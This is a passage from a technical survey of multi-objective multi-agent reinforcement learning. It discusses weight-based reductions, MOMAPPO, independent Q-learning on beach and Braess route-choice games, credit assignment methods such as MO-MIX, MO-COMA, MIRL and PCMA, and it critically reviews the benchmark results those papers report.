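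Finally, published results should state whether the agents acted on their own observations or on pooled ones. In the heavy-item game, where only one robot sees the colour, a controller with both observations achieves a hypervolume of 0.25, measured from (0, 0), while the best front for separate robots has a hypervolume of 0.125. Someone comparing a centralised algorithm with a decentralised one on this game might conclude that the centralised one had learned twice as well, even though both had found the best possible policies for the information they had. Sharing information only during training doesn't cause this problem if each agent acts on its own observations during evaluation.

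## Training by reducing the game to a simpler problem

Well-developed algorithms exist for training several agents on one objective and for training one agent on several objectives. The simplest way to train agents on a multi-objective game is therefore to reduce it to one of these problems. A researcher can fix the weights on the objectives, which leaves several agents with one score each, or merge the agents, which leaves one agent with a reward vector. The researcher can also simplify in both ways at once by letting each agent learn alone from its own weighted score.

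Felten and colleagues included all of these approaches in MOMAland in 2024. They meant them as baselines for later work to build on, and did not aim for maximum efficiency. According to MOMAland's *Learning algorithms*, the approaches work under different conditions:

| Approach | Trade-offs found | Rewards | Utility | Observations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed weights with any multi-agent algorithm | one | any | linear, one per agent | any |
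| MOMAPPO, which repeats this for many weights | several | team | linear, one for the team | any |
| merged agents | depends on the algorithm | team | any, one for the team | discrete |
| independent Q-learning | one | individual | linear, one per agent | discrete |

### Fixing the weights

MOMAland's fixed-weight wrapper replaces every reward vector with a weighted sum. Nothing else about the game changes, so any single-objective multi-agent algorithm can run on it. If the agents share a team reward and use the same weights, a MOMMDP becomes an ordinary multi-agent Markov decision process, and a MODec-POMDP becomes a Dec-POMDP. If their rewards or weights differ, their interests can conflict, and at best they reach an equilibrium.

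The conversion is harmless if the utility is linear, but each training run produces only one joint policy for one trade-off. A user who later wants a different trade-off has to train the agents again, which *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes as impractical.

### Training together and acting separately

The designer of a multi-agent algorithm must still decide what the agents may know while they learn. At one extreme, the agents share everything during and after training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that this assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication. At the other extreme, they never share anything. Most algorithms use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the agents share information only during training. This is possible because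 training usually takes place in a simulator, where the full state is available. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows training to use any information that the agents will lack during execution, including the other agents' policies.

Many of these algorithms use two kinds of neural network: an actor for each agent, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent i draws its action from πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its own observation. The critic can estimate V(s) from the full state s, or Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) from the state and everyone's actions. The agents need the critic only during training.

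Suppose a walker takes a good step while its partner, out of sight, is already falling. A critic given only the walker's own observation would predict a good result, so the crash would count against the step. A critic given the whole state already predicts the crash and does not penalize the step for it.

The algorithms in the MOSMAC results differ mainly in what they centralise. MADDPG's critics take all the agents' actions as input. COMA's critic does too, and COMA also uses it to compare an agent's action with the other actions that agent could have taken. VDN and QMIX have no separate actors and combine the agents' individual action values into a team value.

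MAPPO, the algorithm that Felten and colleagues build on, is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After a batch of runs, it calculates an advantage A for each action, which is how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, it maximises

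min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 2, and ε is 0.2, as in the walker experiment below. Raising the probability to 0.6 increases the expression from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further adds nothing. In MAPPO, each actor sees only its own observation, while the critic sees the full state.

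The central critic helps in some games but not in others. In MOSMAC's task with four tanks, MAPPO did far worse than IPPO, its counterpart without a central critic. On an adapted version of the walkers in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, MAPPO did better, with an average forward distance of 70.5 compared with 6.7 for IPPO.

### MOMAPPO line by line

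MOMAPPO runs MAPPO repeatedly with different weights and keeps the best results:

1. Start with an empty set of joint policies, P, and an empty set of value vectors, F.
2. Choose a vector of weights, w.
3. Normalise the rewards so that the objectives have similar scales.
4. Replace each normalised reward vector with its weighted sum.
5. Train a joint policy with MAPPO until it has used up its budget of steps.
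6. Evaluate the policy in the original game, without weights or normalisation, to estimate its value vector.
7. Add the policy to P and its vector to F if no vector in F dominates it.
8. Go back to step 2 until n weight vectors have had their turn, and then return P.

The published pseudocode never removes an old policy that a new one dominates, although Felten and colleagues describe the result as containing only undominated policies. If the algorithm finds (3, 3) and later (4, 4), an implementation has to delete (3, 3).

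Researchers can choose the weights in step 2 in several ways. An even grid is simplest, but its size grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights spaced 0.1 apart, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Training for 500,000 steps on each vector would take 1.5 billion steps for six objectives.

Optimistic linear support (OLS) uses earlier results to reduce the number of training runs. It tries weights at which policies it has already found are tied, because a new policy could bring the largest gain there. Suppose runs at the two extreme weightings gave policies with values (10, 0) and (0, 10). These policies are tied at equal weights, where each has a weighted value of 5. If a run at equal weights finds nothing above 5, no other weights can lead to an improvement, so the search can stop after three runs. This holds only if every run finds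 the best policy for its weights, which training a neural network does not guarantee. MOMAland lists MOMAPPO with OLS, but the published experiment used evenly spaced weights.

Normalisation prevents an objective with large values from dominating one with small values, but it also changes what the weights mean. If it divides the first objective by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, equal weights on the normalised rewards correspond to weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 on the original ones. A policy trained with equal weights on the normalised rewards may therefore be a poor choice for a user who values the original objectives equally.

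Step 7 compares estimates, so chance affects which policies the algorithm keeps. Suppose two policies are both worth (2, 2), but the evaluation estimates them at (2.1, 2.1) and (1.9, 1.9). The algorithm then overrates the first and rejects the second. Evaluating the returned policies again in new runs corrects the overrating but doesn't recover the rejected policy.

Felten and colleagues ran MOMAPPO on MO-MultiWalker-Stability, a MODec-POMDP, with 20 weight vectors and 500,000 steps for each. All their measures of the front improved on average during training. In the run with the largest hypervolume, 4 of the 20 joint policies were undominated.

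A policy that is the best for some positive weights is never dominated, because a dominating vector would have a higher weighted sum. An unlucky choice of weights therefore cannot explain why the other 16 policies were rejected. Unless the evaluation misjudged them, most must have been worse than the best policy for their weights. The walkers' rewards make this quite likely, because dropping the package subtracts 100 from both objectives. A team that still drops it often will probably lose to one that has learned not to, whatever weights the two teams trained with. Each of the 20 teams also has to learn to walk from scratch.

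### What linear weights cannot find

On a graph with one objective on each axis, all vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Finding the best policy means pushing this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an achievable vector. If the front has a concave part, the last point the line touches is always to one side of that part. This is why no weights selected (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10).

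A grid of weights can also miss vectors that are not in a dent. Suppose the middle policy were worth (6, 5) instead of (4, 4). It would be the best policy for weights on the first objective between 5/11 and 5/9, and two of 20 evenly spaced weights are in this range. If it were worth (5.2, 4.9), the range would be only about 0.495 to 0.505, and none of the 20 weights would be in it. A finer grid would include a weight in that range, but no weight makes (4, 4) the best.

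Choosing at random between the policies on either side of a dent makes up for it only if users judge by the average. Some non-linear functions select points in a dent, but using one in step 4 of MOMAPPO would make it maximise the wrong quantity, because MAPPO adds up rewards step by step.

### Merging the agents

MOMAland's wrapper for merging agents combines their observations, treats their joint action as a single action, and returns the sum or average of their reward vectors. This turns the game into a multi-objective problem with one controller. Felten and colleagues tried two existing single-agent algorithms on this kind of problem.

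Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) learns by imitating its own best runs. A network receives the state, a desired return vector and the number of steps left, and it learns to predict which action led to such a return in the past. A user can later ask for any of the returns it has achieved. The method is meant for deterministic games. If an action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the network learns to choose it when a user asks for (1, 0), but the user gets (0, 1) half the time.

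Generalised Policy Improvement Linear Support (GPI-LS) assumes a linear utility. Like OLS, it trains next on the weights with the largest potential improvement. When it acts, it compares the actions its policies for various weights would take and picks the one with the highest estimated return for the current user.

Felten and colleagues tested PCN and GPI-LS on MO-ItemGathering with two robots, three colours and an eight-by-eight grid. They trained each algorithm for 150,000 steps with each of five random seeds. The two algorithms reached similar hypervolume and expected utility, and PCN found one more solution on average. PCN can keep policies in concave parts of the Pareto front and GPI-LS does not, so the extra solution may be one that only a user with a non-linear utility would want. Both algorithms controlled the robots as a single merged agent, so the comparison does not show whether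 separate robots would have done worse.

Merging suits MOMMDPs best, where every agent sees what the controller sees, though the number of joint actions limits it to small teams.

In a MODec-POMDP, a merged controller may produce trade-offs that separate agents cannot reach, as it would in the game where only one robot sees the item's colour. MAPPO avoids this because each actor uses only its own observations.

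In a MOSG, adding up the rewards removes the conflict between the agents. MO-Connect4 is an extreme case because whatever one player gains on any objective, the other loses. The sum is therefore zero after every move, and the controller has nothing to learn. In less extreme games, the controller does learn something, but its policy is one that would suit a single owner of all the agents. Since the sum doesn't depend on how the rewards are divided, training doesn't discourage a plan in which one robot collects everything.

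### Letting each agent learn alone

In independent Q-learning, every agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(o, a) of the future reward for each observation o and action a. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After receiving the reward vector R and the next observation o′, it makes the update

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [w · R + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)],

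where the maximum is over its next actions a′. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest result.

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The method therefore works with individual rewards and different weights, and the computation per agent does not depend on the number of other agents. But the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025) note in *MOMA-AC* that this often made early independent learning methods unstable. Like other methods with fixed weights, independent learning also finds at most one outcome per run, even if the game has several equilibria.

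Felten and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment on two versions of the beach game. One was the version with 50 tourists described earlier, and the other had 100 tourists and a capacity of 5 per section. In both, 70% of the tourists were type A, half started in section 1 and half in section 3, and everyone weighted capacity and mixture equally. The tourists learned from either the reward for their own section or the total reward for the whole beach. Learning from the total led to a higher total, as it had in 2018.

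The best arrangement compared earlier for equal weights, with four sections of 2A + 2B and 34 tourists in the fifth, helps to explain why. A tourist of type A who moves from the crowd to a quiet section raises their own weighted reward from 0.10 to 0.67, because a section with five people is much more pleasant than one with 34. But the quiet section becomes slightly too full and less evenly mixed, so the weighted total for the beach falls by 0.10. Tourists who learn from their own section's reward will therefore break up this arrangement, while those who learn from the total have a reason to stay.

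Even with the better signal, the tourists did not do well. The team's reward was higher during early exploration than later in training, so they found good arrangements and then lost them. Felten and colleagues conclude that independent learners need an additional way to coordinate. The learning rate of 0.5 may have contributed. Half of each new estimate came from the latest outcome, so a tourist could give up a good choice after one bad day caused by others.

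In the Braess network of MO-RouteChoice, 4,200 drivers travel from s to t through v, through w, or through both by taking the shortcut from v to w. The game has only one state, but merging the drivers into a single agent is infeasible because there are 3⁴²⁰⁰ joint actions, a number with 2,004 digits.

When the drivers' only objective was to minimize travel time, independent Q-learning led them to the equilibrium in which everyone takes the shortcut and the average travel time is 18. When they put a weight of at least 0.5 on tolls, they learned not to take the shortcut, and the average was 15. Even a weight of 0.1 on tolls reduced the average somewhat.

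A simplified version with invented travel times reproduces these results. Suppose the roads from s to v and from w to t are narrow and take 3 + 6x minutes, where x is the share of all drivers using that road. The roads from v to t and from s to w are wide and always take 9 minutes, and the shortcut takes no time.

If the drivers split evenly and ignore the shortcut, each narrow road takes 6 minutes and every trip takes 15. But a single driver who takes the shortcut uses two narrow roads and needs only 12 minutes, so everyone has a reason to take it. Once all the drivers do, each narrow road takes 9 minutes and every trip takes 18. Nobody gains by switching back, because the wide roads also take 9 minutes. Removing the shortcut would make everyone's trip faster, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

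The network charges marginal-cost tolls, so drivers pay for the delay they cause to others. The toll is 6x on a narrow road, where x is the share of drivers using it, and zero elsewhere. At the even split, a narrow road takes 6 minutes and has a toll of 3, while a wide road takes 9 minutes and is free. For a driver who puts weight w on time and 1 − w on money, the weighted sum of time and toll is 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w on the narrow road and 9w on the wide road. Taking the shortcut replaces a wide road with a narrow one, so it is better for the driver only if 3 + 3w is less than 9w, which requires w to be above 0.5. At w = 0.9, most drivers still take the shortcut, but the average travel time falls to about 16.9 minutes.

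The threshold is 0.5 because the tolls have the same unit as the travel times. If the tolls were in cents per minute of delay, a much smaller weight would be enough. All drivers in the experiment had the same weights. If the weights differed, drivers who don't mind paying would keep taking the shortcut and undo part of the improvement.

Independent learning probably worked better here than on the beach because each agent has so little effect on the others. One driver who tries a random route changes the time on a narrow road by less than a hundredth of a minute, so the others can learn from fairly stable travel times. On the beach, a single tourist who joins a section with four others lowers the section's capacity reward by about 10%.

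### What later work has reached

Several later papers test newer methods against reductions like these, some of them on the same games. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* used the walkers and the three drone tasks, with ten seeds each. In its experiments, every agent has its own weights, which depend on what it observes. The table compares its method, AA-MAMORL, in which a central critic takes everyone's weights into account, with MADDPG trained on weighted sums and with GPI-PD, a single-agent method adapted to several agents. Each cell contains the average weighted return and the hypervolume:

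| | AA-MAMORL | MADDPG on weighted sums | GPI-PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walkers** | −25.8; 3,346 | −100.9; 20 | −103.3; 13 |
| **Surround** | 615.7; 318 | 405.4; 261 | 405.2; 71 |
| **Escort** | 613.8; 185 | 316.0; 46 | 269.0; 385 |
| **Catch** | 528.1; 216 | 397.8; 124 | 315.2; 252 |

The difference is clearest for the walkers. A return of about −100 is roughly what a team gets for dropping the package immediately, so the two older methods probably never learned to walk. On the drone tasks, AA-MAMORL always has the highest weighted return, but GPI-PD has a larger hypervolume on Escort and Catch. The paper presents GPI-PD's results as evidence that single-agent methods cannot handle several agents, but these two hypervolumes do not support that claim.

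*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares a method that learns separate weights for each agent against MAPPO with equal weights. In Catch, drones trained with the learned weights caught the target in 94% of runs, compared with 53% for MAPPO. In Escort, the average rewards were almost the same, at 34.3 for the learned weights and 33.7 for MAPPO. Walkers trained with the learned weights carried the package further (93.6 against 70.5), but this could be chance, since there were three seeds and the standard deviations were 31 and 21.

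These scores cannot be compared with those from 2024 because the papers changed the games. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* added a separate reward for the team's success and redefined the individual rewards. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of Escort with a larger map, random starting positions, a target that changes direction four times per run, and rewards between −1 and 0.

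The most direct test of the reductions, by Callaghan and colleagues, used other games, in which different agents control the joints of a simulated robot and the two objectives are mostly speed and low effort. They trained one network that takes the weights of the objectives as an input, and compared it with separate training runs for each set of weights and with agents that learn independently. In the better of its two versions, the single network had a significantly higher expected utility than the separate runs in six of seven set-ups, and than the independent learners in all four set-ups with several agents. The simpler version was ahead of the separate runs in only four of the seven and of the independent learners in two of the four, so part of the advantage came from the underlying algorithm. The independent learners often found at least as many undominated policies as the network, but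 most of the extra ones were of little use.

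## Training agents on reward vectors and learned preferences

Even when the weights are fixed, a team of robots that receives the reward (1, 1) can't tell from it which robot earned the red point and which earned the green one. An agent without this information will also repeat actions that had nothing to do with the reward, and this gets worse as the team grows. If each of ten agents independently adds 0 or 1 to the team's total with equal chance, each agent's own choice accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the total, and the rest is noise to that agent.

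Giving every agent its own reward removes this noise but can remove the reason to cooperate, as it did for the tourists who learned only from their own section of the beach. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) calls this a reward dilemma. Separate rewards can speed up learning, especially in large teams, but may leave agents that need each other unable to coordinate.

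### Difference rewards and shaping

An early answer was to compare what the team received with what it would have received without the agent's contribution. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where a₋ᵢ contains the other agents' actions and cᵢ is a default action such as standing still. With reward vectors, the subtraction applies to each objective separately. If robot 1 stands still while robot 2 collects both items, robot 1 gets (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0) and robot 2 gets (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1).

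The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does in that step, so it shifts all of the agent's options by the same vector and preserves any Pareto dominance between them. On the beach, the tourist who left the crowd raised their own weighted reward by 0.57 but lowered the beach's total by 0.10. Their difference reward would also fall by 0.10, without any noise from the sections they did not affect. Over several steps, however, an agent's earlier actions influence the state and therefore the subtracted term, so difference rewards may change which policies dominate.

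The agents' difference rewards need not add up to the team's reward. If a heavy red item requires both robots, each robot's difference reward is (1, 0), so the two add up to (2, 0), but the team receives only (1, 0). The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team, would give each robot (0.5, 0). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the mismatch matters when an algorithm uses difference rewards as learning targets, and that Shapley values take much more computation. For ten agents, an exact calculation needs the rewards of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible teams.

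Potential-based shaping adds rewards that guide agents during a run. A designer chooses a vector Φ(s) that expresses how promising each state is on each objective, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is zero at the end of the run, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. Since the first state does not depend on the policy, shaping shifts every policy's value vector by the same amount and preserves all dominance relations between policies. The same holds for single decisions. But if all agents receive the same extra rewards, they cannot tell from them how much each agent contributed.

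Xia and Herrmann mention earlier work that applied both techniques to cooperative games with several objectives. Difference rewards require computing what the reward would have been without the agent, which is easy when the reward is given by a formula, as in the beach problem, but hard in a complicated simulator. Later methods learn from experience how much each agent contributed.

### MO-MIX: splitting the team's value

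*MO-MIX* (2023), by Hu, Luo and colleagues, extends QMIX, one of the algorithms in the MOSMAC tests, to MODec-POMDPs. Each agent has a network that receives the agent's observation, its last action and the user's weights w, and retains information from earlier steps. For every action a, the network estimates a vector Qᵢ(a) with one component per objective. The agent takes the action with the highest w · Qᵢ(a). Observations contain many more numbers than w, so Hu and colleagues feed in seven copies of the two weights to keep them from having too little effect on the network's estimates.

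During training, a second network mixes the agents' estimates into a value vector for the team. This network has a separate track for each objective, and on each track the team's value cannot fall when an agent's value rises. The agents do not need the network after training.

The restriction is meant to guarantee the Individual-Global-Max principle, as *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) calls it, under which the joint action is best by the team's estimates if each agent picks the action that is best by its own. With one objective it does, but some games do not fit the restriction. One example is the two robots with one move left, a team reward and equal weights, where going for different items is worth 1 to the team and going for the same item is worth 0.5. If robot 1's own value for red were at least as high as for green, red would have to be at least as good for the team whatever robot 2 did,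 which is false when robot 2 also goes for red. If robot 1's value for green were higher, the same problem would arise when robot 2 goes for green.

Separate tracks help here. The team scores on red if at least one robot goes for red, so the red track can satisfy the restriction, and so can the green one. But each robot still has to choose between red and green. Suppose each values red at (1, 0) and green at (0, 1). At w = 0.8, both prefer red by 0.8 to 0.2, and the team gets 0.8 instead of the 1 it would get if they split up. This example shows that, with several objectives, the restriction on the tracks does not make the separate choices jointly optimal, contrary to what Hu and colleagues state. Training could still find the right answer by giving the two robots values on different scales, though nothing in the design ensures this.

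In practice, MO-MIX did well in its own tests. In a version of Spread, three agents had to stay close to three landmarks (objective 1) and away from each other (objective 2). Hu and colleagues compared MO-MIX with QMIX trained from scratch for each of many weight vectors:

| | Training episodes | Hypervolume | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MO-MIX** | 75,000 | 11,081 | 40.4 |
| **QMIX, 41 weight vectors** | 1,025,000 | 9,448 | 17 |
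| **QMIX, 101 weight vectors** | 2,525,000 | 9,792 | 21 |

In a StarCraft battle with attack and escape as objectives, MO-MIX reached a hypervolume of 7,372 after 5 million steps, while repeated QMIX reached 6,227 after 41 million.

MO-MIX has this advantage partly because it reuses experience. A run that turned out badly for one set of weights may be a good example for another, whereas each separate QMIX training uses nothing from the others. MO-MIX also records the trade-offs it has found and trains more often with weights from the parts of the front where solutions are sparse. Without this adjustment, it did worse on all four measures that Hu and colleagues used.

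An agent in MO-MIX has to compare the values of all its actions, so the actions must be discrete. Hu and colleagues tested MO-MIX with only two objectives, although the design allows more.

### Credit for each objective

Xia and Herrmann extend COMA to several objectives. Their critic sees all the agents' observations and actions and predicts a vector Q(o, a) with one component per objective. Agent i's credit is

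Aᵢ = Q(o, a) − E[ Q(o, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)) ],

where the average is over actions aᵢ′ drawn from the agent's own policy while the others' actions stay fixed. For continuous actions, which nobody can list, eight random samples replace the full average.

Suppose robot 1 and robot 2 each choose at random between red and green, and robot 1 goes for red while robot 2 goes for green. The team's value is (1, 1). If robot 1 had gone for green, the value would have been (0, 1), so robot 1's average over its two choices is (0.5, 1) and its credit is (1, 1) − (0.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). Likewise, robot 2's credit is (0, 0.5). Both robots received the same reward, but their credits show which objective each one helped. This method compares an agent's action with the average over its own policy, whereas a difference reward compares it with a fixed default action.

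The simplest version, MO-COMA, multiplies the credit vector by the team's weights and updates the policy with the resulting number. The order of averaging and weighting makes no difference, so with an exact critic, weighting the rewards first and using ordinary COMA would give the same number. Keeping the vector may make the critic easier to train, but it adds information to the update only if the agents weight their credit differently.

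### Learning weights from their effect on the team

This is the idea behind MIRL, the main method of Xia and Herrmann. The user sets the team's weights, and each agent also has weights of its own, which start out close to the team's and change during training:

1. The agents act, and the critic computes a credit vector for each one.
2. Each agent's own weights turn its credit into a single number, which updates the policy.
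3. The agents act again with the new policy, and the team's weights determine how good the result is.
4. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each agent's weights would have changed the update in step 2, and moves the weights in the direction that would have helped the team.

If the team does better when one agent concentrates on the task and another saves energy, the two agents' weights should diverge, even though the user's weights stay the same. In MIRL-S, each agent has one set of weights for the whole game. In MIRL-D, a small network computes new weights at every step from what the agent has seen.

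Xia and Herrmann tested both on their four games with energy use as a second objective. In Spread, three agents cover three landmarks. In Formation, they space themselves evenly on a circle, and in Line, along a line. In Reference, two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the other one knows, and sending messages costs energy. Every method had 5 million steps per task and seed. Apart from MO-MIX, all of them divided these steps among 21 separate trainings with different team weights, or about 238,000 steps each. The table shows hypervolume with standard deviations over three seeds, and "PPO" is the version whose critic sees everyone's actions:

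| | MO-MIX | PPO | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | 1213.48 ± 131.15 | 1512.17 ± 19.41 | 1570.08 ± 8.61 | 1581.40 ± 30.05 | 1594.55 ± 20.34 |
| **Formation** | 1525.67 ± 333.53 | 1975.36 ± 40.19 | 2178.79 ± 23.31 | 2187.33 ± 7.91 | 2196.13 ± 15.76 |
| **Line** | 1239.09 ± 433.07 | 1696.68 ± 8.88 | 1958.71 ± 26.19 | 1957.49 ± 22.05 | 1965.89 ± 24.11 |
| **Reference** | 2016.33 ± 69.76 | 2413.35 ± 36.78 | 2567.07 ± 21.76 | 2587.41 ± 28.06 | 2587.44 ± 27.99 |

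MO-COMA accounts for most of the improvement, with a lead of 4% to 15% over PPO. The learned weights of MIRL-D add another 0.4% to 1.6%. On Line, MIRL-D's lead over MO-COMA is well within one standard deviation, and MIRL-S is slightly behind. Even on Spread, where MIRL-D's lead is largest, it is only about 1.9 standard errors, too little to rule out chance with three seeds. Still, MIRL-D comes first on all four tasks, so the learned weights may well help a little.

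MO-COMA's lead over PPO is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The published settings list a recurrent policy for MO-COMA and ordinary layers for PPO, and the learning rates differ too. Ordinary COMA was also not tested on weighted rewards, which would show whether keeping the reward vector contributes anything.

The results for MO-MIX are probably worse than they need to be. Its agents could only stay still or move in one of four directions, presumably at full strength, while agents trained with the other methods could also push gently. Energy use is the square of the push, so two half-strength pushes use half as much energy as one full push, and an agent that can't push gently can't reach the most energy-efficient policies. Xia and Herrmann also trained MO-MIX on weights spaced 0.05 apart, which Hu and colleagues had found clearly worse than a spacing of 0.0125.

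MO-MIX has the best Spread score, 0.07 compared with 1.20 for MO-COMA, but it had an advantage on sparsity. Xia and Herrmann evaluated it at weights 0.0125 apart, which allows up to 81 solutions instead of 21, and more solutions in the same region leave smaller gaps.

### Different preferences for one team goal

The method PCMA, from *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the reward vector only as a training aid. The team has one goal, such as winning a battle, with a reward that seldom arrives. Each agent also receives a vector of guiding rewards, such as damage dealt and health lost, and has its own preference, a set of weights pᵢ. It maximises

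Uᵢ = J_team + pᵢ · Jᵢ,

where J_team is the expected team return and Jᵢ the agent's expected guiding returns. The guiding rewards may differ between agents, so the games are MOPOSGs. The user does not choose a trade-off, since only the team's goal counts in the end.

A theorem in the paper describes when different preferences help. Let every agent take one small learning step of size η. Let bᵢ be a vector whose k-th component measures how much the team gains, to a first approximation, when agent i improves its k-th guiding objective. If p̄ and b̄ are the averages over the N agents, the team's gain is at least

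η Σ ‖∇ᵢ J_team‖² + ηN(p̄ · b̄ + κD) + o(η).

The first term is the progress the agents make by following the team's reward directly. The product p̄ · b̄ measures how well the average preference suits the team. D is half the average squared distance between two agents' preferences and measures how much the preferences differ. The term o(η) is negligible for small steps.

All this depends on an assumption about κ. For every agent whose preference differs from the average,

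(pᵢ − p̄) · (bᵢ − b̄) ≥ κ‖pᵢ − p̄‖², with κ > 0.

In other words, an agent that puts more weight than average on an objective must also help the team more than average when it makes progress on that objective. By the theorem, preferences that differ in this way help, but it does not prove that training will find them. Sometimes identical preferences are best. For example, if b₁ = (3, 1) and b₂ = (2, 1), the first-order gain is highest when both agents put all their weight on the first objective, so that D = 0.

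An example in the paper's appendix makes the same point. Two agents each choose a position on a line. The team wants them centred on 0 and 1 apart, so the best positions are 0.5 and −0.5. One guiding objective pulls each agent towards +1 and the other towards −1. After training, the results are:

| Weights of agent 1 | Weights of agent 2 | Positions | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 and −0.25 | −1.5625 |
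| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

The preferences in the last two rows are equally diverse, but swapping them turns the best result into the worst. If the agents had ignored the guiding rewards and followed only the team's reward, they would also have reached 0.5 and −0.5. In this example, the different preferences correct a distortion that the guiding rewards introduced. Guiding rewards are more useful when the team's reward is rare, as in the paper's larger tests.

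PCMA has to learn the preferences. Each agent has a planner network that takes the agent's observation and samples a preference from a learned distribution, and the agent's policy takes this preference as an input. The planner is trained on the team's return plus a small bonus for preferences that differ between agents. A second theorem shows that the policies stay close to an equilibrium if the preferences change slowly. If each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most ρ < 1, and the equilibrium moves by at most m per step, the remaining distance settles at no more than m/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, this bound is 10m.

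The paper compares PCMA with three algorithms that give all guiding objectives equal weight. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three seeds:

| | PCMA | MAPPO | MADDPG | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread (two agents)** | 100 | 80 | 38 | 27 |
| **Predator-Prey** | 96 | 91 | 68 | 60 |
| **Catch** | 94 | 53 | 87 | 24 |
| **StarCraft, 3 marines** | 97 | 97 | 50 | 83 |
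| **StarCraft, 2 stalkers and 3 zealots** | 100 | 97 | 63 | 93 |
| **StarCraft, 8 marines** | 87 | 80 | 23 | 0 |

PCMA is first or tied for first on every task, but it leads the best alternative by more than 7 points only on Spread. That task suits it particularly well. The agents succeed if they cover both landmarks, and the two guiding objectives are closeness to landmark 1 and closeness to landmark 2. With equal weights, every point on the straight line between the landmarks has the same total distance to them, so the guiding reward gives an agent no reason to stand at either one. An agent that prefers one landmark goes there, so giving the agents different preferences almost solves the task.

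The paper's road intersection test uses a different training algorithm, SAC, and no planner. Cars from the north and east give slightly more weight to efficiency, and the others give slightly more to safety. In the first setting, 69.6% of the cars got through, compared with 68.6% for SAC without preferences, a difference within the noise. In the second, an extra term kept the two groups' preferences apart. Collisions fell from 32.1% to 23.3% of cars, while the success rate stayed at 68%. However, 29% fewer cars per hour completed the crossing. The cars had become more cautious, and the new trade-off between safety and efficiency is not clearly better.

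### Do different preferences help in themselves?

If a team has a shared reward and known weights, giving the agents different preferences cannot raise the best result the team can achieve. The team's best joint policy is an equilibrium when every agent uses the team's weights, because no agent could improve the team's result by deviating. Different preferences can help only by making this policy easier to find.

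They could do so by fixing credit assignment, or by giving the agents different roles, as the two robots show. Suppose both robots choose at random and have equal weights on red and green. Going for red gives the team (1, 0.5) on average, and going for green gives it (0.5, 1). Each choice is worth 0.75, so even perfect credit assignment gives neither robot a reason to change, although splitting up would be worth 1. If robot 1 has weights of (0.6, 0.4) instead, red is worth 0.8 to it and green 0.7. Robot 2, with the opposite weights, prefers green, so the robots split up.

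Random noise in training would usually break the tie too, as can other differences between the agents. In MO-COMA, for instance, all agents share one policy network, but each has an identifier as an input. This may be why learned weights improve it so little. Xia and Herrmann find the clearest gains on Spread and Reference, and attribute the small gains on Formation and Line to the simpler coordination in those tasks. They acknowledge that none of their tasks separates the agents' roles clearly enough to link the learned weights to particular behaviour.

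PCMA's ablations test preferences more directly. One version draws each agent's preference at random, and another gives all agents the average preference. The paper concludes that the planner's coordinated choices matter, rather than diversity itself. A small diversity bonus sped up early learning, and a large one slowed it down. But all these tests used the two-landmark version of Spread, where agents that share a preference get either the same landmark or no guidance.

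Training agents with and without counterfactual credit, and with common, random and learned preferences in each case, would better separate the effects of credit and preferences. The tasks should be ones where the objectives do not simply correspond to the agents' roles. On the present evidence, better credit explains most of the gain in Xia and Herrmann's tasks, and different preferences help mainly where agents need to do different jobs.

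### When each agent's utility is private

In *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, the individual preferences belong to the agents' users, whereas in the work described so far a designer could freely change them. An agent does not see the other agents' preference weights while it acts. Rewards are individual and observation is partial, so the games are again MOPOSGs.

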